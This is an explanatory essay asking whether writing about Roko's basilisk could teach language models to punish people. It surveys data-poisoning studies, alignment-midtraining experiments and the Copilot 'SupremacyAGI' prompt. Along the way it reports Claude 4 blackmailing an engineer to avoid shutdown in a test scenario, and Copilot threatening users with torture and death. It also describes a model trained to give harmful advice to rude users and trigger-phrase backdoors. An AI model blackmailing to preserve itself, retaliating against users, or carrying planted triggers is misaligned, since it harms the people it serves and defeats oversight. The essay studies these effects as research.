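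Roko's rule for choosing victims fits an assistant badly. Everyone who uses a chatbot meets half of his condition by knowing that AI exists, but nobody can fail to help create an assistant that is already running. The model would have to change "did not help to create me" into something like "did not do what I said", which would leave little of Roko's argument. An assistant whose developer is about to replace it is in a position much more like HAL's. If the basilisk's rule has any effect here, it probably makes a model less likely to apply the pattern to itself.

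The benevolence of Roko's AI is more of a worry, because everything a model learns in post-training about the Assistant's good character counts against the Assistant being Skynet, but less clearly against it being Roko's AI. Marks and colleagues also consider the possibility that a model is writing a story in which a helpful Assistant later becomes corrupt, like the main character of *Breaking Bad*, even though the Assistant has no plan to. A kind AI that turns out to torture people would fit that plot, but so would HAL, which is helpful until the crew begin to doubt it. The basilisk adds the idea that an AI could do terrible things and still consider itself good.

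The speaker in accounts of the basilisk is a human warning other people about an AI. These accounts often address the reader as "you", as a chatbot addresses its user, but the likeness is superficial. A model trained on them should mainly get better at giving the warning. To make the threat, it would have to switch to the role of the AI. It could also take the reader's place, as a mind that has heard about the future AI and must decide whether to help it. It would then be applying the basilisk to itself, but as a possible victim.

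### Hyperstition

In Viewpoint Magazine, Haider called the basilisk a hyperstition, a story or idea that helps to bring about what it describes. The word combines "hype" and "superstition" and comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that formed around the philosophers Nick Land and Sadie Plant at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land, whose definition Shanahan and Singler quote, wrote that superstitions are merely false beliefs, whereas hyperstitions "function causally to bring about their own reality". His example was capitalist economies, in which confidence can produce growth.

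The 421 essay *Hyperstitions and Cognitohazard* compares this with a rumour of a bank run, which can cause a real run by making depositors withdraw their money. A hyperstition is supposed to go further, because the future thing seems to cause its own beginning. The basilisk looks like an ideal case, because fear of the future AI leads people to build it, and it can then carry out the punishment they feared. The essay concludes that it might not be hard to get people to build a genocidal AI with believable threats.

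421 retells the thought experiment inaccurately, with an evil AI that can travel through time. Its conclusion also depends on people believing the threat, which is a serious problem because there is little sign that fear of the basilisk has led anyone to build an AI.

AI safety researchers use "hyperstition" to mean a loop in which people produce stories about how AI systems behave, the stories become training data, and the data shapes how the systems actually behave. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* describes this loop and estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full time. Calling the basilisk a hyperstition in this sense only restates the hypothesis. Controlled training experiments are needed to test whether the loop has any real effect.

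If frightening stories can make models worse, publishing stories about benevolent AIs for developers to collect as training data might make them better. Shanahan and Singler discuss this hope under the heading "Alignment Through Hyperstition", although they mention the basilisk only as background. In a long conversation in March 2024, Shanahan coaxed Claude 3 Opus into imagining its own future, and it described itself as a "cybernetic shaman" and a "digital bodhisattva" who would guide humanity to enlightenment. Shanahan and Singler take such conversations as evidence that models trained on existing stories already tend towards benevolent AI roles. The evidence is weak because Shanahan had introduced many of the themes himself, but it conflicts with the idea that the web's most frightening AIs dominate what a model learns.

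Some members of the online communities that experiment with Claude spread sinister AI-written text anyway. Shanahan and Singler suggest that these members may believe a model learns more from varied material. Another argument is that a model able to play many characters, including tricksters, is easier to steer towards good ones. If so, removing the basilisk from the training data could make a model slightly harder to steer.

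## The case that it adds little to what models already read

If a developer deleted every page about Roko's basilisk from a model's training data and changed nothing else, a sceptic would expect the finished model to behave exactly as before. The deleted pages would be a tiny fraction of the data, and hardly any recommend that an AI punish people. The model would still have read about hell, jealous gods and murderous computers, and could form the idea of a punishing AI from those. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, so the sceptic must rely on indirect evidence about how much basilisk text exists and how models learn from such text.

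### How much text there is

Anyone can use the search tool infini-gram to count how often a phrase occurs in some public training corpora. The *API Endpoint* section of its guide lists RedPajama (2023), with 1.39 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), DCLM-baseline (2024), with 4.34 trillion, and OLMo-mix-1124 (November 2024), with 4.58 trillion. For example, "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, or about once every 590,000 tokens.

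Nobody seems to have published the same counts for "Roko's basilisk", "Skynet", "HAL 9000" and "paperclip maximizer". Such counts would need careful interpretation, because Skynet is also the name of a family of British military satellites, and a search for "Roko's basilisk" would miss pages that call it only "the basilisk". Wikipedia's public page views are another measure of fame, but they don't measure how much text a developer collects, because a widely read article is still only one article.

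As a rough estimate, suppose 100,000 pages discuss the basilisk at 1,000 tokens each. The number of pages is a guess, and the length is somewhat below DCLM-baseline's average of about 1,470 tokens per document. Together the pages would contain 100 million tokens, or about 0.0007 per cent of a 15-trillion-token corpus. In the main experiment on AI discourse in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), documents about misbehaving AIs made up about 1 per cent of a model's training data, some 1,500 times the basilisk's estimated share.

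The guess of 100,000 pages would have to be badly wrong to change this conclusion. With a million pages, the basilisk's share would still be 150 times smaller than 1 per cent. If each of the 100,000 pages names the basilisk once, the name is about 250 times rarer than "University of Washington" is in RedPajama. That frequency seems plausible for an internet thought experiment, and may be too high.

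The basilisk is also a small part of what models read about AI. Tice and colleagues built a blocklist to remove text about AI, and it flagged 9.30 per cent of their pretraining data. At that rate, a 15-trillion-token corpus would contain about 1.4 trillion flagged tokens, roughly 14,000 times the estimate for the basilisk. They deliberately made the list broad, so it flags any document that names Skynet or HAL 9000, or contains both a word such as "robot" and a word such as "dangerous". It even flagged a news report about a public meeting on military ethics. Text that portrays AI as hostile must therefore total much less than 1.4 trillion tokens, but it would have to total thousands of times less for the basilisk to make up a large part of it.

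### Why a small share could still matter

A model can learn some things from very few examples, so rare text is not necessarily harmless. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, the largest about 20 times the size of the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training data, each made up of a little ordinary text, a fixed trigger phrase, and several hundred random tokens, in that order. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

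The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. By the estimate above, basilisk text makes up about four times that share of a corpus and contains over 200 times as many tokens.

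Models can also learn a false claim from a modest amount of text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave finished models extra training on synthetic documents that all supported one invented fact. The models usually began to accept it after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

| Text | Amount | Share of the training data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues' planted documents | 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% for the largest model | Gibberish after the trigger |
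| Slocum and colleagues' documents about one invented fact | 1–5 million tokens | About half of the documents in the extra training | Models begin to accept the fact |
| Text about the basilisk (estimate) | 100 million tokens | 0.0007% of 15 trillion | Unknown |
| Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AIs | 5.5 billion tokens | 1% | More bad choices on some test questions |

If the number of tokens matters, text about the basilisk falls short of the amount in the last row by a factor of only 55, not 1,500. Tice and colleagues list it as an open question whether a fixed quantity of text is enough to shape how an AI character behaves, however large the corpus. So the scarcity of text about the basilisk does not by itself show that the text is harmless.

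A trigger phrase planted in training data is a weak analogy for a meme scattered across it. In Souly and colleagues' planted documents, gibberish always followed one particular phrase, and the rest of the training data did not contradict that pattern. Pages that mention Roko's basilisk continue in many different ways, with a definition, a joke about Elon Musk, an objection from decision theory or a review of *Black Mirror*. The planted documents also contained the behaviour the attackers wanted, whereas very little text about the basilisk shows a chatbot threatening somebody for failing to help it. If a model learned from the phrase "Roko's basilisk" in the way the poisoned models learned from their trigger, it would learn to follow the phrase with text about the basilisk, as we would expect of any model trained on such pages.

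The effect of a trigger is also narrow. In a related experiment, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and it kept writing English after phrases that only looked similar. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the habit. An assistant goes through a lot of later training that never mentions the basilisk, so a weak habit might well fade.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the resulting model complied with them whenever the trigger appeared. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. This result is less reassuring, because it means a few examples can plant seriously harmful behaviour, at least when each one demonstrates it.

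Dilution probably affects how readily a model brings a subject up. When Slocum and colleagues trained models only on documents about an invented fact, the models tended to mention it when answering unrelated questions. Adding an equal number of ordinary web pages, along with a marker at the top of each synthetic document, greatly reduced this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a similar pattern inside the models, where using fewer documents or more unrelated text left a fainter trace of the implanted information. These changes also affected how far the models accepted the information. The experiments began with mixtures in which at least half of the documents were about a single claim. At one token in 150,000, text about the basilisk should make a model only very slightly more likely to raise the subject unprompted.

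### What a model learns from a denied claim

Another reason to doubt that basilisk text influences models is that probably very few pages endorse the argument. A sceptic could go further and say that most of them explain, refute or mock it, but nobody has measured the proportions, and that claim may give the writers too much credit. LessWrong and RationalWiki discuss the objections at length, but magazines and press releases often leave them out.

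Even so, refutations would protect a model only if it learned the denial as well as the claim. Slocum and colleagues tested something close to this by implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, using 40,000 documents for each. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's decision about joining a new league, and others absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The researchers counted a model as believing a claim if it used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged and represented it internally much as it represents true statements.

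The researchers then added warnings to the documents. One version put a sentence at the top stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were false, and another included the phrase "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked.

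Only one approach prevented this completely. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations, each opening with an instruction that told the model certain facts were false and that it must pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary, truthful character. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document reduced belief without eliminating it. Web pages are documents and seldom tell the reader to pretend, so a joking tone may not make text about the basilisk harmless.

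A warning label is different from a refutation, however. Below the label, each of Slocum and colleagues' documents supported the false claim throughout. A magazine article that describes the basilisk for ten paragraphs and adds that most people reject it is fairly similar. An article that argues against the basilisk throughout also teaches the model the reasons for rejecting it. Consistency mattered too. When the researchers revised a set of poor documents to agree with one another and state the claim more directly, the models believed it much more strongly. Writers about the basilisk disagree about whether the AI is kind, whom it punishes and whether the argument works, so their writing is unlikely to implant a deep belief in any one version.

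Two other findings are less helpful to the sceptic. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents looked made little difference, so a model might learn as much from an anonymous forum post as from a philosopher's rebuttal. For the same number of documents, models also applied a claim more widely when the documents were more varied, and text about the basilisk is varied.

*Represented but misread* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that language models simply overlook the word "not", although it examines how models read denials, not how they learn from them. It tested two models, before post-training, on true and false negated statements. A simple test of the models' internal activity separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. But when asked, both models answered "False" almost every time, and one tended to rank the statements the wrong way round. Post-training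 fixed the answers. So a model can register a denial and still answer as if it had not, which makes its answers a poor guide to what it has learned.

More basically, it is unclear which claim a model would learn from all this text. Slocum and colleagues used documents that repeated a falsehood about the world. But the claim repeated most consistently on pages about Roko's basilisk is that it is a thought experiment about an AI that punishes people. This is true, so a model that learns it has not been misled.

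### Punishing gods and vengeful machines before 2010

Much of Roko's pattern is far older than the web. In the Gospel of Luke, a servant who knew what his master wanted and did not do it receives many blows, while one who did not know receives few. In Matthew, people go to everlasting fire because they failed to feed the hungry and visit prisoners. In the Book of Judges, an angel curses the town of Meroz because its people did not come to the Lord's help in battle. The Greek gods punish omissions too. In the *Iliad*, Artemis sends a monstrous boar to ravage Calydon because its king left her out of a sacrifice.

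Even the idea that the message endangers whoever hears it has a precedent. In *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974), the American writer Annie Dillard retells a story in which an Arctic hunter asks a missionary whether he would have gone to hell if he had never heard of God and sin. The missionary says no, not if he did not know. The hunter then asks why the missionary told him.

Machines and other artificial beings were also taking revenge in fiction long before LessWrong existed. The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) kills the people its maker loves because he abandoned it. In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that there is one now, and a bolt of lightning kills the man who runs to switch it off. Discussions of rational choice already included threats with enormous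 stakes, such as Pascal's mugging, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* dates to an account by Yudkowsky in 2007.

Roko added fairly little to these examples. His AI does not exist yet, it punishes people for failing to create it, and it does so because they could predict that it would. Popular retellings usually drop the part about prediction. What remains is close to a jealous god, and plenty of people describe AI in religious terms without mentioning Roko. Shanahan and Singler treat the basilisk as one of several implicitly religious thought experiments about AI and the singularity, so removing it from what models read would leave the others.

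Someone who worries about the basilisk can answer that an assistant is more likely to resemble the AIs it has read about than Artemis. That is a reasonable point about which character a model is likely to adopt. But older stories already give a model everything it needs to write a punishing AI on request, so a chatbot's convincing performance would not show that it had learned the role from Roko.

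### Knowing about the basilisk and acting like it

A model can explain the basilisk without accepting the argument, and it could accept the argument without being inclined to punish anyone.

Beliefs that a model picks up from documents can affect what it does. Slocum and colleagues trained models on articles containing invented facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the models practical tasks in which the temperature mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven. For most of the invented facts, the models relied on the false information in their work, even though a programming task looks nothing like the articles they had read.

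The false temperature did not change the model's goal, however, which was still to help somebody bake a cake. If a model came to accept Roko's argument in the same way, the comparable result would be bad advice, such as telling an anxious user that the threat was real or recommending a large donation to AI research. That would be harmful, but the model would be acting like a frightened believer, not like the basilisk. To act like the basilisk, it would also have to regard itself as the AI in the story and adopt that AI's goals, and a belief about ovens involves neither step.

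Whether a model accepts a claim can also depend on the situation. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers cannot assume a model believes what they have tried to implant, since it may be playing a role or responding to the context. Similarly, if a chatbot calls the basilisk nonsense in one conversation and speaks as the basilisk in another, neither answer shows what it would do in a task where it had some power over a person who had refused to help it. To find out whether reading about the basilisk affected its behavior in that task, researchers would have to give the same task to an otherwise identical model that had never read about it.

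## Whether text about misbehaving AI changes how models behave

Nobody has published that comparison for the basilisk, but several research groups have made similar ones for writing about AI in general. They train almost identical models on different amounts of text in which AIs behave well or badly, then compare the results. People who worry about the basilisk and sceptics disagree mainly about whether such text shapes the finished assistant. The sceptics expect later training to overwhelm any such effect.

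If large amounts of text about misbehaving AIs are harmless, a single thought experiment is almost certainly harmless too, but finding that such text is harmful would not show how much of the harm comes from Roko's basilisk.

### Models trained with and without text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of Turner's hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than the largest commercial models have. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens and midtrained it on another 50 billion. The four main versions differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text from which a blocklist had removed most mentions of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which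 showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions based on published work on AI safety, each offering one good and one bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated synthetic documents about AIs in similar situations, with roughly 2,800 documents per question in which the AI behaves well and 2,800 in which it behaves badly. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. These held-out questions test whether training on the documents also affects a model's behavior in situations the documents don't cover.

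The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action. It includes two extra versions that got the bad documents only near the end of training. For the last column, the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read about AI | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
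| Web text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad documents added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad documents added in a short final stage | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Guessing would produce the bad action half the time, so the ordinary model did only a little better than guessing. Adding bad documents throughout training raised its rate of bad choices from 45 to 51 per cent on the matched questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. The good documents had a much larger effect on both sets of questions.

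After post-training, the model that had read bad documents throughout did better than the ordinary one, 21 per cent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when the researchers added the bad documents only near the end, the models did much worse on both sets of questions and were still worse than the ordinary model after post-training. Half of what the models read in that short final stage was synthetic.

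Text about the basilisk is normally mixed into pretraining data with the rest of the web, which is closer to the version in which the damage disappeared. Adding a large collection of frightening essays about AI during midtraining would be closer to the other version.

Removing AI text reduced bad choices on both sets of questions, which is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the blocklist removed machine learning tutorials along with science fiction and warnings, and the resulting model learned very little about AI. The filtered model showed more antisocial traits than the ordinary one on a separate personality test, which asks, for example, whether it is okay to destroy someone's business as payback. Tice and colleagues think it had probably learned little about how an AI should behave and answered closer to chance. Post-training removed most of the differences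 on this test.

The appendix names only a few of the 32 fictional AIs on the blocklist, and the basilisk is not one of those named. Even if it isn't on the list, the filter would have removed most pages about it, because it also excludes any document that names MIRI or combines "AI" with a term such as "existential risk". The filtered model was therefore probably trained on very little text about Roko's argument, but the same was true of nearly every other topic related to AI.

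By the earlier estimate, about 3 million of the 500 billion pretraining tokens concern the basilisk, while the blocklist flagged about 46 billion. If every flagged token had the same effect, text about the basilisk would account for roughly a thousandth of a percentage point of the 14-point gap between the ordinary and filtered models. Some texts certainly matter more than others, but text about the basilisk would have to be about a thousand times as influential as the average flagged text to move the result by one point, and the study's margins of error are one or two points.

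Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, because pretraining is expensive, and their models were too small for realistic tasks. A model that picks the bad answer when given two options may not do anything similar when it has to generate that answer itself.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to repeat part of this work on a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of bad documents, and a third on neither. They then gave all three reasoning training, which rewards correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and similar subjects. They left out safety training so it would not hide the effects of the documents.

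On Tice and colleagues' two-choice questions, the copy trained on good documents did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, particularly on the held-out questions, and all three copies chose the good action much more often than the smaller models had. According to OpenAI, the effects of the bad documents tended to disappear after reasoning training.

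The researchers then used tests that looked less like the documents. In seven conversational tests, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. On a test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad documents did best. In agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks instead of just answering, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. These tests covered behaviors such as secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding problems.

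The conversational test closest to the basilisk gives the model a strong reason to blackmail a person who is about to replace it. The copy trained on good documents behaved better on this test than the copy trained on bad ones, but the copy trained on bad documents did not blackmail more often than the copy trained on neither. This was also the only conversational test on which behaviour did not improve during reasoning training, so reasoning training cannot be relied on to remove every kind of threat.

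OpenAI's researchers have no good explanation for why bad documents sometimes helped. They suggest that training on text about failures may help a model learn more quickly what to avoid, or that the documents may have made the models better at detecting when they were being tested. They also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few. That is still over three times the estimated amount of basilisk text in an entire training corpus, and these models were trained on it all together, shortly before reasoning training. If that much concentrated text about misbehaving AIs has no clear effect in realistic tasks, the scattered pages about Roko's argument probably have none either.

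### The dispute over Claude's blackmail

In a fictional test scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 models read company emails and learned that an engineer was about to shut them down and was having an affair. They often threatened to expose him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have spread from other parts of post-training. The third possibility was that the safety training had a gap, which Claude filled with what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI acts in such a story.

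Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved largely because nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model did not use tools or act by itself. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, though misbehaviour was still quite common when the AI was called Claude. They infer that another name makes the model less likely to act as the character it learned in safety training.

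If models misbehave because of expectations they picked up in pretraining, giving them better expectations should help. The researchers therefore trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that live by Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. The prompt for these stories asked for a superintelligent AI, which made them nearly the opposite of the basilisk. None was written to be about blackmail, but misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly. A larger set that combined documents about the constitution with positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate series of runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

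These experiments measured the benefit of good text. Kutasov and colleagues only inferred the harm of bad text, since they did not train a Claude without science fiction or with extra stories about evil AIs. They write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Anthropic went further on X, saying it believed the "original source" of the behaviour was text that portrays AI as evil. Press coverage made the claim stronger still, as in Leistner (2026), headlined *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*.

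*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical post from May 2026, objects that the research has little to do with the claim that made it famous, namely that writing about misaligned AI is the root of misalignment. Many large accounts shared Anthropic's message as if the company had proved this. The post points out that the most effective training instead used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test itself.

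Anthropic's defenders can answer that the cause of a problem and its best cure are separate questions. The advice may work better than the stories, but the stories still show that text resembling pretraining data can change how often a model resorts to blackmail, which makes earlier text a plausible cause. They do not show that text about evil AIs in particular was to blame, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. In Tice and colleagues' main comparison, good documents reduced bad choices by 36 points, while an equal share of bad documents increased them by only 6, so a large benefit from good text is a poor guide to the harm done by bad text. OpenAI's blackmail result also counts against Anthropic's explanation, although it came from a different model.

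Even if the model learned blackmail in pretraining, it need not have learned it from stories about AI. Thrillers and news reports often describe people who threaten to reveal an affair when they are about to lose something. A model that treats the emails as the opening of a drama could imitate any of these people.

The AI Futures Project has an obvious interest in the dispute because it writes scenarios about how AI might go wrong. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group accepts that text about misbehaving AI can make models misbehave, but says this usually requires extremely prominent text and little later training to counteract it. The group also calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean", since thousands of stories about AI already exist. This is a good defence of any one author, including anyone who writes about Roko's basilisk, but a weaker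 defence of frightening AI stories as a whole.

### Stories about people who retaliate

A more recent experiment shows that a model can learn something like retaliation from very few stories, none of which involves an AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes rude and insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Those 100 stories are 500 to 1,000 words each, about the length of a novel in total.

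The researchers then had another model play a user with everyday questions on topics such as medicine, money and home safety. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on stories without sabotage gave harmful advice to rude users less than 1 per cent of the time.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the punishing-AI template, because the model harms people for how they treated it. The users had asked for ordinary advice, which counters the objection that people will see such behaviour only if they ask for it. Unlike Roko's AI, the helper in the stories has no plan to influence anyone and turns on someone who has been rude.

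The training also favoured the effect much more than anything on the web does, in ways that don't apply to pages about the basilisk. GPT-4.1 was already a finished assistant when the researchers trained it on these stories, and they tested it without any further training. Each of the 100 stories showed the harmful behaviour in action, and the training included no stories of a helper responding well to an insult.

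According to *Story Imprinting*, an assistant picks up habits more readily from characters who resemble it. In one experiment, helpful characters began talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained assistant mostly talked about bees. Characters connected with Yale or Cambridge also influenced it more than otherwise identical characters from less prestigious universities.

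By this rule, Roko's original AI should have more influence than Skynet, since it is supposed to be good. But the AI in most retellings is a harsh and distant judge, much less like an assistant than the polite helper in the stories. The finding also weakens the assumption that models learn how to behave mainly from the AIs they read about, because an assistant may have more in common with a courteous human adviser than with any machine in fiction.

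### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how closely the tests resembled the training text. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents to match particular questions, and OpenAI found that the same documents had less effect on tests that resembled them less. The effects of Anthropic's stories did carry over to unfamiliar situations, but its documents explained the reasons for good behaviour, and many described Claude by name instead of an unknown fictional AI.

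Tice and colleagues also tried adding stories with admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than their targeted documents. They suggest that this may be because novels are mostly plot and scenery, or because their small models could not apply a lesson from an adventure story to a decision about AI safety. Anthropic used larger models and stories written to illustrate a specific set of principles. If the first explanation is right, articles about the basilisk should affect models somewhat more than fiction does, because they are mostly compact descriptions of what an AI would do and why.

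Later training matters at least as much. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with models of up to 110 billion parameters, using a game in which the models chose crews for trading voyages. Some models were first trained on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. All were then trained on 8,192 examples of the game in which both aims led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which aim was right.

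When the two aims later conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. But a small number of demonstrations could outweigh a much larger number of documents. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour profit, that figure fell to 13 per cent. Changing the same number to favour the charter cut profit-seeking from 92 to 46 per cent in the model trained on documents about profit.

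Baines and colleagues also found that the two charter-trained models were still almost indistinguishable in conversation. Both described the charter accurately and favourably, although one had largely stopped following it. A chatbot's stated opinion of Roko's argument would be an equally poor guide to its behaviour.

This helps to explain why Anthropic's improvements survived later training while OpenAI's mostly faded. Anthropic followed its documents with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which pushed the model in the same direction, while OpenAI's reasoning training was unrelated to its documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced their examples with reinforcement learning, using a model that did not reason before answering, the advantage from reading about the charter shrank from 34 points to 8. Later training would be less favorable to any influence from the basilisk than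 it was to either company's documents, because developers deliberately train assistants to be kind to people.

Descriptions also had less effect than demonstrations, and text about the basilisk is almost entirely description. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the game examples to see whether the models would apply them anyway. Reading about the charter raised compliance with these two rules from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing any AI following them.

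Other recent studies disagree about how deeply documents can change a model. Researchers often find that a model that learns to cheat for reward during training also begins to misbehave in other ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which documents that broke the model's association between cheating and being bad stopped the misbehaviour from spreading. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), however, a model came to say that cheating was compatible with good behaviour and defended this view in debate, but the misbehaviour spread anyway.

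The experiments tested models only as assistants or fairly ordinary AI agents, not as superintelligences like Roko's AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger is concerned the problem may become far worse when models start to regard themselves as superhuman, because what people have written about superhuman AIs is much more negative. The basilisk is an example of such writing, so it could affect a future model more than it affects today's. The same could be true of every other story about a malevolent superintelligence, and nobody has tested whether the effect exists.

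### What follows for people who write about the basilisk

These results are not a good reason to stop writing about Roko's basilisk. The clearest harm came from many documents or stories that demonstrated bad behaviour, concentrated near the end of training, with little afterwards to correct it. An article that explains a thought experiment has none of these features. Refusing to write it would leave the existing pages in place and give readers one fewer explanation of why the argument fails, much as LessWrong's ban did.

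Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI often describe an AI that considers a harmful action, sees its appeal and decides against it. A cautious writer can do something similar in an article on the basilisk by explaining why a benevolent AI would have no reason to punish anybody once it existed.

Somebody could instead use a model to produce thousands of stories in which a friendly assistant takes revenge on its users, then publish them where developers collect training data. That would be much closer to what the experiments tested. Even then, the effect would depend mainly on whether developers selected the stories for a late stage of training and what they did next.

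Developers have far more influence than writers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes adding reflections based on a set of good values to about 10 per cent of pretraining documents, over 10,000 times the basilisk's estimated share of the text, so that a model develops a well-behaved character from the start. Tice and colleagues found that adding good documents worked nearly as well without removing the web's frightening material, so a developer worried about the basilisk would probably gain more by adding good examples than by removing every page that mentions it.

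In Anthropic's blackmail result, an AI threatened someone to avoid being shut down. The link between that behavior and science fiction is a hypothesis. Neither the result nor the hypothesis is evidence that Roko's post taught a model to punish people.

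## Whether any chatbot has behaved like the basilisk

Since 2023, several chatbots have publicly threatened people, and some of the threats sound much like Roko's. In a loose sense, a chatbot behaves like the basilisk if it threatens or punishes people for failing to create, serve or obey it, and nobody has told it to play that role. Roko's AI, however, punishes only people who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. A chatbot that demands obedience from everyone acts like an ordinary tyrant, and a model could have learned about tyrants almost anywhere.

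The prompt matters in judging these cases because a language model continues whatever text it gets. It also matters whether an AI wrote the text, since people can fake a screenshot or post in an AI's name.

### Copilot as "SupremacyAGI"

In February 2024 a Reddit user found a message that made Microsoft's chatbot Copilot answer like a dictator, and the message went viral. Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI* gives the wording. The user wrote that they disliked the chatbot's new name, SupremacyAGI, and the law requiring them to answer its questions and worship it, though both the name and the law were made up. They asked to keep calling it Copilot and said they would feel more comfortable "as equals and friends".

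Copilot often played along. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* quotes a typical reply, in which it told the user that it was their superior and master. It warned another user, "You will be punished with pain, torture, and death." In other replies it claimed that it could watch everything people did, hunt them down with drones and cyborgs, and erase their memories. It cited a "Supremacy Act of 2024", whose penalties included prison and a brain implant to control the offender's thoughts.

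The prompt mentioned none of these punishments, so the model added them. But the prompt did include the AI's grand name and the duty to worship, and a legal duty normally comes with penalties. The prompt's request to be equals and friends also gave the model something to refuse, and the typical reply refused it in almost the same words the prompt had used.

Some replies were gentler. In one from The Daily Dot's *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’* (2024), Copilot called itself the user's "supreme leader" and "ultimate friend", said it knew what was best for humanity, and promised that people who obeyed had nothing to fear. This is closer to Roko's benevolent AI than to Skynet, although human dictators talk this way too. None of the replies in these reports threatens people for failing to help create the AI. When a user asked how humanity had ended up in this position, Copilot answered that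 "we" went wrong by creating SupremacyAGI, which then set out to enslave everyone. Copilot was blaming the AI's builders, whom Roko's AI would have spared.

It is unclear how often the prompt worked. One person who reproduced the replies needed a few tries, and users naturally shared the most alarming results.

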